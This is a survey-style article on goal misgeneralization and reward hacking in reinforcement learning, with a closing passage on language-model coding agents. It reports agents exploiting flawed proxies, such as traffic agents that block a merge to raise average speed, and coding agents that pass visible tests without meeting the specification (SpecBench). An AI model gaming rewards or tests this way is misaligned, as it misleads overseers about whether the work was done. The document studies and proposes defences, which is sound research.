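When an agent does badly in a new environment, its perception may have failed, so that its features no longer represent what matters. It may instead have lost its skill, or it may still be skilled but pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the last two. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, its skill failed and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent still moved smoothly through the obstacles, but its aim failed. It kept following the bot even though it lost reward at each wrong sphere and could observe these losses, and it did worse than it would have by acting at random.

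In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) propose a formal test for whether a path came from an agent pursuing a goal or from a device that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. They built example paths on a 20 by 20 grid. The test gave a probability above 99.9 percent that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7 percent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to write for anything much larger than a grid.

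Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after brief retraining. Otherwise, the failure is one of skill. The categories can still overlap, because an agent that has never learned to recognise a coin may look like one that doesn't pursue it.

### Too many features or too few

Perception can fail in two opposite ways. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate them by splitting an agent into an encoder $\rho_0$, which turns images into features, and a decision policy $\pi_0$, which turns features into actions. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible value $V^*$, then has two parts:

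$$\underbrace{V^* - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0, \pi)}_{\text{recognition regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\pi} V(\rho_0, \pi) - V(\rho_0, \pi_0)}_{\text{decision regret}}$$

Suppose the best possible agent scores 10, the best decision policy that uses this encoder scores 7, and the actual agent scores 4. The encoder then accounts for a regret of 3 and the decision policy for another 3.

An over-specific representation contains the features the task needs along with irrelevant ones. A self-driving car might encode the make of every car around it, then treat an unfamiliar make as an unfamiliar situation. The representation still contains the needed information, so most of the loss is decision regret. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with encoders that keep only controllable features. An under-specific representation leaves out something the task needs and keeps a stand-in for it, as when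 a robot recognises the landmarks along a course but not the obstacles. No decision policy can recover the missing information, so the loss is mostly recognition regret.

Hüyük and colleagues measured decision regret and recognition regret in a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. During training, the colour of the key and door indicated the door's position: red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test, they were always grey. The researchers first retrained only the decision policy in the test mazes, then the whole agent. The gain from the first step estimates decision regret, and the further gain from the second estimates recognition regret. The two add up to at most 1.

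| What the agent saw | Total regret in test | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered maze | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| False doors hiding the real one | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All three agents had done almost perfectly in training. The first had mostly kept too much, and the second, which could rely only on colour, had kept too little.

### The argument that capacity makes this worse

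A larger network can store more of each observation. Reward doesn't identify which parts of the observation matter, and irrelevant parts often correlate with reward during training. Together, these claims suggest that larger networks should pick up more irrelevant features and do worse when those features change.

The claim about correlations is well supported. Sonic's scoreboard is one misleading correlation, and training on levels in a fixed order can create many more. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of the 16 Procgen games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

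A small calculation supports the claim about reward. Suppose the right action is a number $s$, and the agent sees two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first always equals $s$. The second equals $s$ in some levels and $-s$ in others. The agent's action is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If $x_2 = s$ in every training level, any weights that add up to 1 earn full reward. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. In a level where $x_2 = -s$, the agent's action is $0.5s - 0.5s = 0$, whatever the right action is. If training includes both kinds of level, only $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ earn full reward.

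Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 misleading ones that were scrambled differently in each level. For a simplified one-step task, they proved that gradient descent doesn't remove the misleading weights, so a gap between training and test performance must remain.

A network doesn't necessarily store everything it has room for. Song and colleagues showed agents only the scrambled part of each observation, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each training level. DQN's original network, with about 600,000 parameters, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, a convolutional network with residual connections and 622,000 parameters, could memorise 2 levels but not 5. A deeper IMPALA with 823,000 parameters couldn't memorise even 2. The largest network memorised least, although these networks differ in design much more than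 in size. Earlier experiments on grid mazes found that networks with more parameters memorised more.

Hüyük and colleagues varied capacity more directly by giving the encoder in the key-and-door maze between 1 and 64 output channels. Smaller encodings reduced decision regret, as the argument predicts, because they had less room for irrelevant features. But the smallest ones kept the colour cue and lost the door's position, so recognition regret rose and total regret didn't improve. In this maze, capacity affected the kind of failure more than its severity. The test covers only one set of mazes, and it varies the size of the encoding rather than the whole network.

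### Larger networks on unseen levels

Direct comparisons mostly contradict the argument's conclusion. In their linear control task, Song and colleagues added layers that only multiply their input by a matrix. Several such matrices in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the extra layers add parameters but no new policies. Yet the gap between training and test performance shrank as layers were added or widened, and the combined matrix had smaller weights. The researchers attribute this to implicit regularisation, in which gradient descent in a larger network tends towards simpler solutions even though the objective doesn't reward them.

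Results with nonlinear networks depended on the task. Agents trained on ten scrambled versions of a simulated control problem often generalised better with wider or deeper networks, but the gain depended on the activation function, and some deep networks trained poorly. On CoinRun, a platform game in Procgen, larger fully connected networks also scored higher. However, these networks trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so they may have scored higher because they learned the game better rather than because they overfitted less.

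Song and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Three versions of one design, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all scored the full 10 points in training but only 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 respectively on new levels. Across all designs, scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5, so design made much more difference than depth did within this one design.

Cobbe and colleagues ran the clearest test of width. They trained PPO agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game for 200 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels. The agents used IMPALA networks with the normal number of channels, twice as many (about 4 times the parameters) or four times as many (about 16 times the parameters). The learning rate was divided by the square root of the width factor. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, fairly consistently across the 16 games. The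 smaller network design from DQN almost completely failed to learn. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already compared the two designs on CoinRun, with training sets of up to 16,000 levels, and had also found that the IMPALA design did better on new levels.

These experiments are old and used small networks, and few newer tests isolate the effect of size. Zheng and colleagues' agents improved on held-out levels as networks and training budgets grew together, which is consistent with the older results but doesn't separate the effect of size from that of more training.

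The amount of training data also had a large effect. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

None of the Procgen comparisons tests agents on levels that break a correlation found in every training level. In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, in both training and test levels, so an agent that runs right and ignores the coin appears to generalise perfectly. Larger networks can therefore handle new layouts better while relying just as much on a shortcut that the test doesn't detect.

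### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Pong has such a shortcut. The computer opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so the paddle's height helps predict where the ball will go. Standard agents learn to base their actions mainly on the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested this with two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, and in the other, the opponent is invisible. Neither change should make the game harder, and Delfosse and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents trained on the altered versions do just as well. The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with six kinds of input, most of which masked the background. Scores range from −21, a total loss, to 21, a perfect win.

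| Input | Ordinary game | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

Masking the background helped a great deal, although results for the white boxes varied widely, from −2 to 20. The reason isn't obvious, because the masked images still contain the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks relate nearby objects more easily, and that without the background, the ball near the agent's own paddle becomes the easiest cue to use. Results from the agent that received a list of object properties support this indirectly. Its input had no background and gave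 the ball's exact position, but it still lost every point in one altered game and nearly every point in the other, so good perception alone didn't prevent the shortcut.

Masking can also remove useful information. In a version of Riverraid with a differently shaped river, agents with masked input scored between 2,700 and 2,940, while the agent that saw the whole screen scored 6,689. All masked agents also did much worse in Freeway when the traffic behaved differently. The experiments compare inputs, so they don't show whether a larger network would follow the opponent more or less.

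### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents with the IMPALA network on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so it correctly specified the goal. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The test broke this correlation by placing the coin anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

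The agents were at most weakly attracted to the coin, but two results differ on whether they ignored it completely. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

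The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of a level instead of the coin, while the actor seems to have learned to move right. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases.

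Agents pursued the coin far more often when it was placed at random in just 2 percent of training levels, and higher percentages helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coin over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variation in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner reduced the problem, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

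### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

In Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld, the agent learns an unintended goal even though the rules and objects stay the same. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster attacks. If the agent has a shield, the attack destroys the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

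The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little reason to learn when shields stop being useful. In the longer test, they often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. They did collect some apples, so their goal was somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields". Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

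Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, until its performance stopped changing, so more of the same training probably wouldn't have helped. The short episodes never penalised shields directly, but they contained information about the right goal, since the agent earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield.

### Which goal an agent learns

When several goals fit the training data, the network and its training history influence which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version and traced the preference to an arbitrary colour channel that the agents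 had learned to use to detect the goal. The agents' apparent goal was therefore at least partly a result of how they processed the image.

In a later study, shape mattered more than colour to which objects agents chose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would prefer in 90 percent of pairs left out of the fit. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when their features no longer earned reward.

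Their model of this process gives each feature a value, and training raises the values until the goal object's total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and the agent learns colour and shape equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. If the agent first learned to seek a red diamond, red and diamond already have 2 each, so the red cross starts with a total of 2. Training then adds 1 each to red and cross, so red ends with 3 and cross with 1. Diamond keeps its 2, although the agent is no longer rewarded for reaching diamonds. The model was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, but it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

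### How rare the exceptions can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result about how many training levels have to separate the intended goal from a substitute. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the substitute can cost reward, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If

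$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then one of the policies it could find pursues the substitute everywhere.

Suppose a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets a return of 0 in levels where the coin has moved and 1 in the others. If the coin has moved in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent's average return is 0.02 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.03 of the best return could produce this policy, but training that gets within 0.01 couldn't. If the coin has moved in 90 percent of the levels the agent meets later, the same policy falls 0.9 short. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, not how likely training is to find such a policy.

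The proposed remedy is to train on levels chosen to maximise the agent's regret. If the agent ignores a moved coin, levels with moved coins have high regret, so they become more common in training. A second theorem guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. They also need levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

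*CoinRun* (2023) tries another approach, in which an agent considers both "get the coin" and "go right" as possible goals. One version gets a single extra bit of information about which goal is correct. A more cautious version doesn't get this information and aims for the average of the two goals.

### Whether network size affects the goal

Nobody appears to have varied network size in an experiment on goal misgeneralisation in classical reinforcement learners. Langosco and colleagues used the IMPALA network for all their game experiments, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek reused it. Shah and colleagues used one network for each environment, and Brown and Young used a single design with 4.8 million parameters. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work. They also describe a language model with 280 billion parameters that had learned from examples in its prompt to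 ask for unknown values before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. This shows that a very large model can still misgeneralise, but a single model can't show how the problem changes with size.

The theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect either. If a larger network gets closer to the best training return, $\varepsilon$ is smaller, and a few exceptions could be enough to rule out a substitute goal. If training contains no exceptions, both goals earn the same reward, so a closer fit makes no difference. A larger network might also memorise the exceptional levels and keep running right in all the others.

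The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that agents learn simple goals by default because these goals fix fewer parameters, so more parameter settings produce them. Suppose each parameter can take ten values, a simple goal fixes three parameters, and a complex one fixes five. In a network with 10 parameters, $10^7$ settings give the simple goal and $10^5$ give the complex one, a ratio of 100. The ratio is still 100 in a network with 1,000 parameters, so by this calculation size alone wouldn't change the preference for simple goals.

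An experiment would also have to separate an agent's goal from its skill at each network size. A network that can't finish a CoinRun level can't competently pursue the wrong goal, so the failure could seem to appear with size just because larger agents finish more levels. Researchers could train networks of several widths with the coin moved in 0, 1 or 2 percent of levels, tuning the learning rate for each network. They could then count how often agents that reach the end of a test level have passed a coin they could have collected, and compare that with the rate when the coin is invisible.

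## Exploiting a flawed reward

In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups instead of following the course. It was earning the reward its designers had written, but that reward didn't measure what they wanted. The proxy reward is the one an agent trains on, and the true reward is the measure its designers care about. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, by contrast, learned a wrong goal from a correct reward.

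Most of the faults described so far keep a large agent from earning as much reward as it could. Reward hacking could instead get worse because a larger agent is better at earning reward.

### A car that never merges

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control some of the cars in a traffic simulator. The goal was short commutes, but one of the proxy rewards was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp because merging would have slowed the other cars.

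An example with invented numbers shows why stopping pays. Twenty cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and one more is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 22 metres per second, so the average is 22. If it stays where it is, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 25 + 0}{21} \approx 23.8$$

Blocking the merge raises the proxy reward, but the waiting car never arrives. Suppose the stretch of highway is 1,100 metres long. If the car merges, all 21 trips take 50 seconds each, for a total of 1,050 seconds. If it is blocked, the other 20 trips take 44 seconds each, for a total of 880. Once the blocked car has waited more than 170 seconds, the total travel time is worse than if it had merged, and it keeps rising.

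Average speed could still look like a sensible reward to a designer who tested it only in light traffic. If five cars were on the highway and a merge slowed them by the same amount, blocking the merge would give an average of 20.8, below the 22 from allowing it. Blocking gives the higher average only when there are eight or more cars on the highway.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a proxy can be wrong:

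- It can have the wrong weights, so that it counts the right things but gives some of them too much or too little importance. A traffic reward might penalise lane changes too lightly.
- It can use the wrong concept, as when speed stands in for commute time.
- It can have the wrong scope, so that it covers only part of the relevant area or period. A reward for speed near the merge ignores the rest of the road.

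### Nine proxies in four environments

The study used four environments. In the traffic simulator, the true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of restrictions, and the true reward balanced health, economic and political harms. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the agent gave insulin, and the true reward was a low cost of care. The fourth environment was the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. Its true reward combined points with smooth movement.

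Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. The parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. They then measured both the proxy reward and the true reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sharp change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
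| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
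| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, the larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in four of those their behaviour changed sharply. The higher proxy reward rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the larger networks had trained badly, since a badly trained network would be expected to score low on the proxy too.

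In Riverraid, larger agents did better on both rewards. A plane that crashes early earns little of either, so skilful flying probably raised both. A flawed reward can therefore be harmless at every size tested in an experiment, if it mostly encourages the skills its designers want.

Proxies that used the wrong concept did harm in three of four cases, and proxies with the wrong weights did harm in one of four. These samples are too small to support a general rule. The researchers also built the proxies by hand to study reward hacking, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often reward hacking happens in practice.

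The glucose case also depends on what counts as the true reward. Larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but raised the cost of care, which is a failure only if cost is what matters, as it might for a patient who can't afford the treatment. A later study of the same simulator treated health as the true reward and cost as the flaw, and its agents also exploited the flawed reward.

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. Agents that were more capable in these ways also often exploited the proxy more. A small agent that hasn't found an exploit might therefore still find one with more training or better sensors.

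### How sudden the change is

Pan and colleagues call the sharp changes phase transitions. Such transitions would make reward hacking hard to anticipate, because tests on small agents would not show what a slightly larger one would do. Pan and colleagues therefore also propose a task in which monitoring software has to detect policies that behave abnormally, and they test several simple detectors.

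The switch to reward hacking is sudden partly because a car either merges or stays on the ramp, which leaves an agent little room to partially hack the reward. Whether all agents switch at about the same network size is a separate question.

The spacing between network sizes limits how precisely an experiment can show whether a change is sudden or gradual. If seven sizes are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across three orders of magnitude, each is about 3.2 times as large as the one before. A change that looks instant on the graph could be gradual between two neighboring sizes.

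The number of runs at each size matters even more. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition, with hundreds of random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. Some seeds improved suddenly from one size to the next, while others improved steadily.

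The same thing could happen with reward hacking. Suppose the chance that a run learns to block the merge is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one agent at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a clean switch, where every agent below some size merges and every larger one blocks. The results would look like a threshold, although the underlying chance rises evenly. With ten runs per size, the researcher would expect about 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents to block, which would make the gradual rise much easier to see.

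Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold. No run succeeded at the longer sums with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer. Successful runs appeared abruptly at this minimum size, but most runs succeeded only in considerably larger networks. If reward hacking works similarly, the smallest network that can learn an exploit may be much smaller than the smallest one that usually does. A single safe run at some size would then be poor evidence that agents of that size are safe. This is only an analogy, because these transformers learned from examples, not from reward.

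Pan and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that reward hacking can appear or worsen as the networks of classical reinforcement learners grow, but weaker evidence for a threshold at a particular size. To establish a threshold, researchers would have to train many agents at closely spaced sizes around the size where the behavior changes, and report how many exploit the reward at each.

### Whether any proxy is safe

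Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be impossible to hack. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

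Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always makes a definite choice about each room, but not if it can choose at random. For example, if the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, both rewards are 1, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward nearly halves.

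Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, and the true reward doesn't rate them all equally. An unhackable proxy must then either rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the result for finite lists, which requires that the policies' patterns of behaviour don't all lie along a single line.

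The result for finite lists offers little reassurance about neural networks, because they can usually vary their action probabilities continuously. If a larger network can represent every policy that a smaller one can, enlarging the network can add pairs of policies that make the proxy hackable but can't remove any. This definition of hackability is very strict, though, because one such pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse.

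### Why more optimisation can backfire

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens during training. It describes a policy by its visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each visit count times its reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree.

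Suppose a delivery robot can make up to 1 careful delivery and up to 3 reckless ones per hour. The proxy reward is 1 for any delivery. The true reward is 1 for a careful delivery and −0.5 for a reckless one.

| Stage of training | Careful | Reckless | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on careful deliveries reached | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Proxy reward at its maximum | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

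The proxy values careful and reckless deliveries equally, so training first increases both, and the true reward rises. Then the robot reaches its limit for careful deliveries. The only way left to raise the proxy is to make more reckless ones, and the true reward falls. In general, training follows the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible, then turns and continues along the edge. The true reward may fall after any such turn, and is more likely to if the angle between the two rewards is large.

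This suggests a rule for when to stop. If the designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the visit counts drops below

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where the second factor is the length of the proxy's direction, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect. In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit before the turn and 1 after it, so the rule stops training at the turn, when the true reward is 0.5.

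Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to create proxies at different angles to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed for the worst true reward that the angle allows, so it often stopped when the actual true reward would have kept rising.

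In these experiments, the researchers computed the policies directly, without neural networks, and varied how strongly each policy favoured proxy reward over random behaviour. The results therefore show the effect of optimising harder. Larger networks would have the same effect only if they got closer to the proxy's maximum. An agent too small or too poorly trained to get past the point where true reward starts to fall would look well behaved.

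### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this in its definition of reward hacking. The proxy and true rewards must have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

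This definition excludes some cases that the stricter one includes. Under it, an agent that drives better than humans but falls short of the best possible policy isn't hacking its reward, and a reward that was unrelated to the true one from the start doesn't count as a proxy.

The paper proves a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

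Both changes are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's distribution of visits to states and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the agent spends much more time in situations that were rare under the base policy.

Suppose $r$ is 0.8, and under the base policy a car is standing still on the ramp 1 percent of the time. If a new policy raises this to 2 percent and changes nothing else about the mix of situations, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01, and any gain in proxy reward above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a gain in true reward. If the new policy raises it to 20 percent, $\chi^2$ is about 3.6, and the proxy has to rise by more than 1.15 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee a gain in true reward. The guarantee is weaker because the proxy was reliable only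 in situations where the designers had seen it work, and the new policy takes the agent outside them more often.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty based on $\chi^2$ from the proxy reward. They tested it in three of the simulators Pan and colleagues had used. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where values closer to zero are better.

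| Agent | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

In traffic and glucose control, the penalty made a disastrous proxy nearly as good as the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it prevented the harm, but the result was only slightly better than the base policy.

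The penalty has to apply to the situations an agent reaches, not only to its actions. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step differed little from the base policy in any single action. But the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changed actions failed to improve on the base policy there.

The results in the table use the best penalty strength for each environment, and finding it required measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure that reward would have to estimate the correlation and might choose a worse penalty strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition.

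The bound doesn't include network size, so it applies equally to a small and a large network whose policies stay equally close to the base policy. A larger network might find ways to gain more of the flawed reward by moving away from the base policy, and would then need a penalty strong enough to outweigh that gain. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test networks of different sizes, so their experiments don't show how the right penalty strength changes with network size.

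### Agents that reach the goal and then fall

An agent can also exploit a flawed objective when it has no reward function. The deep contrastive agents that learned to reach commanded goals treated every state they reached as an example of success, even if they fell over straight afterwards. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Arrive and Survive* that such agents often ran to a goal and then fell, hit an obstacle or overshot into a wall.

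The cause is in how the method chooses the later states that the critic learns from. It picks nearby moments in an episode more often than distant ones, according to the discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent falls after $L$ steps, only those $L$ steps are available. The chance that a moment picked from an unlimited future would come before the fall is

$$1 - \gamma^{L}$$

which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. The standard method ignores it and gives every action's future the same total weight, however short that future was.

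With a discount factor of 0.99, a future of 50 steps has a survival mass of 0.395, so the standard method overweights it by a factor of $1/0.395$, or about 2.5. The factor is more than 10 for a future of 10 steps and close to 1 for 500 steps. Suppose one action leads to a fall after 50 steps and another keeps the robot upright for 500, and both put it at the goal for 40 percent of its weighted future. Their correct values are 0.16 and 0.40, but the standard method gives both 0.40. Early in training the agent falls constantly, so its data consist mostly of short futures, and it can keep reinforcing the behaviour that made it fall.

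The corrected method, Safe-CRL, weights each of the critic's training examples by the survival mass. It also trains a small extra network to predict the survival mass of an action, and adds the logarithm of that prediction to the score the actor is trained to maximise. The only new information the method needs is whether an episode ended in failure.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 tasks in which robots could fall or run into hazards. They made the walking tasks harder with slippery floors and weaker motors for the humanoid. In every task, the corrected agents on average survived longer and spent more time at the goal. In the hardest humanoid task, the corrected agent spent 474 of 1,000 steps at the goal, compared with 8 for the uncorrected agent. In the simplest task for a four-legged robot, the corrected agent spent 684 steps at the goal, compared with 277, even though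 it reached the goal in fewer episodes (81 percent compared with 87).

Results at two depths help show whether a larger network would have solved the problem. The table gives the average survival time in steps.

| Task | 16 layers, uncorrected | 64 layers, uncorrected | 16 layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walks to a goal | 114 | 146 | 413 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 261 | 300 | 726 |
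| Four-legged robot among hazards | 381 | 491 | 788 |

The deeper uncorrected agents survived a little longer, although in the maze the difference was within the variation between runs. Correcting the objective helped far more than quadrupling the depth. In a separate comparison on the walking tasks, an 8-layer corrected agent matched or beat a 64-layer uncorrected one every time. Extra depth still helped after the correction, and in one humanoid maze performance kept improving up to 256 layers.

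The failure therefore persists in deep networks, but unlike the exploits in the traffic simulator, it may shrink slightly with depth. This trend is uncertain because the uncorrected results cover only two depths, with three runs at one and five at the other. The correction works only if a failure ends the episode, so it would not help with a robot that damages the floor and keeps walking.

### Coding agents

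Coding agents built on language models can also hack a reward, by passing a programmer's tests without doing what the programmer asked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. They defined the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps.

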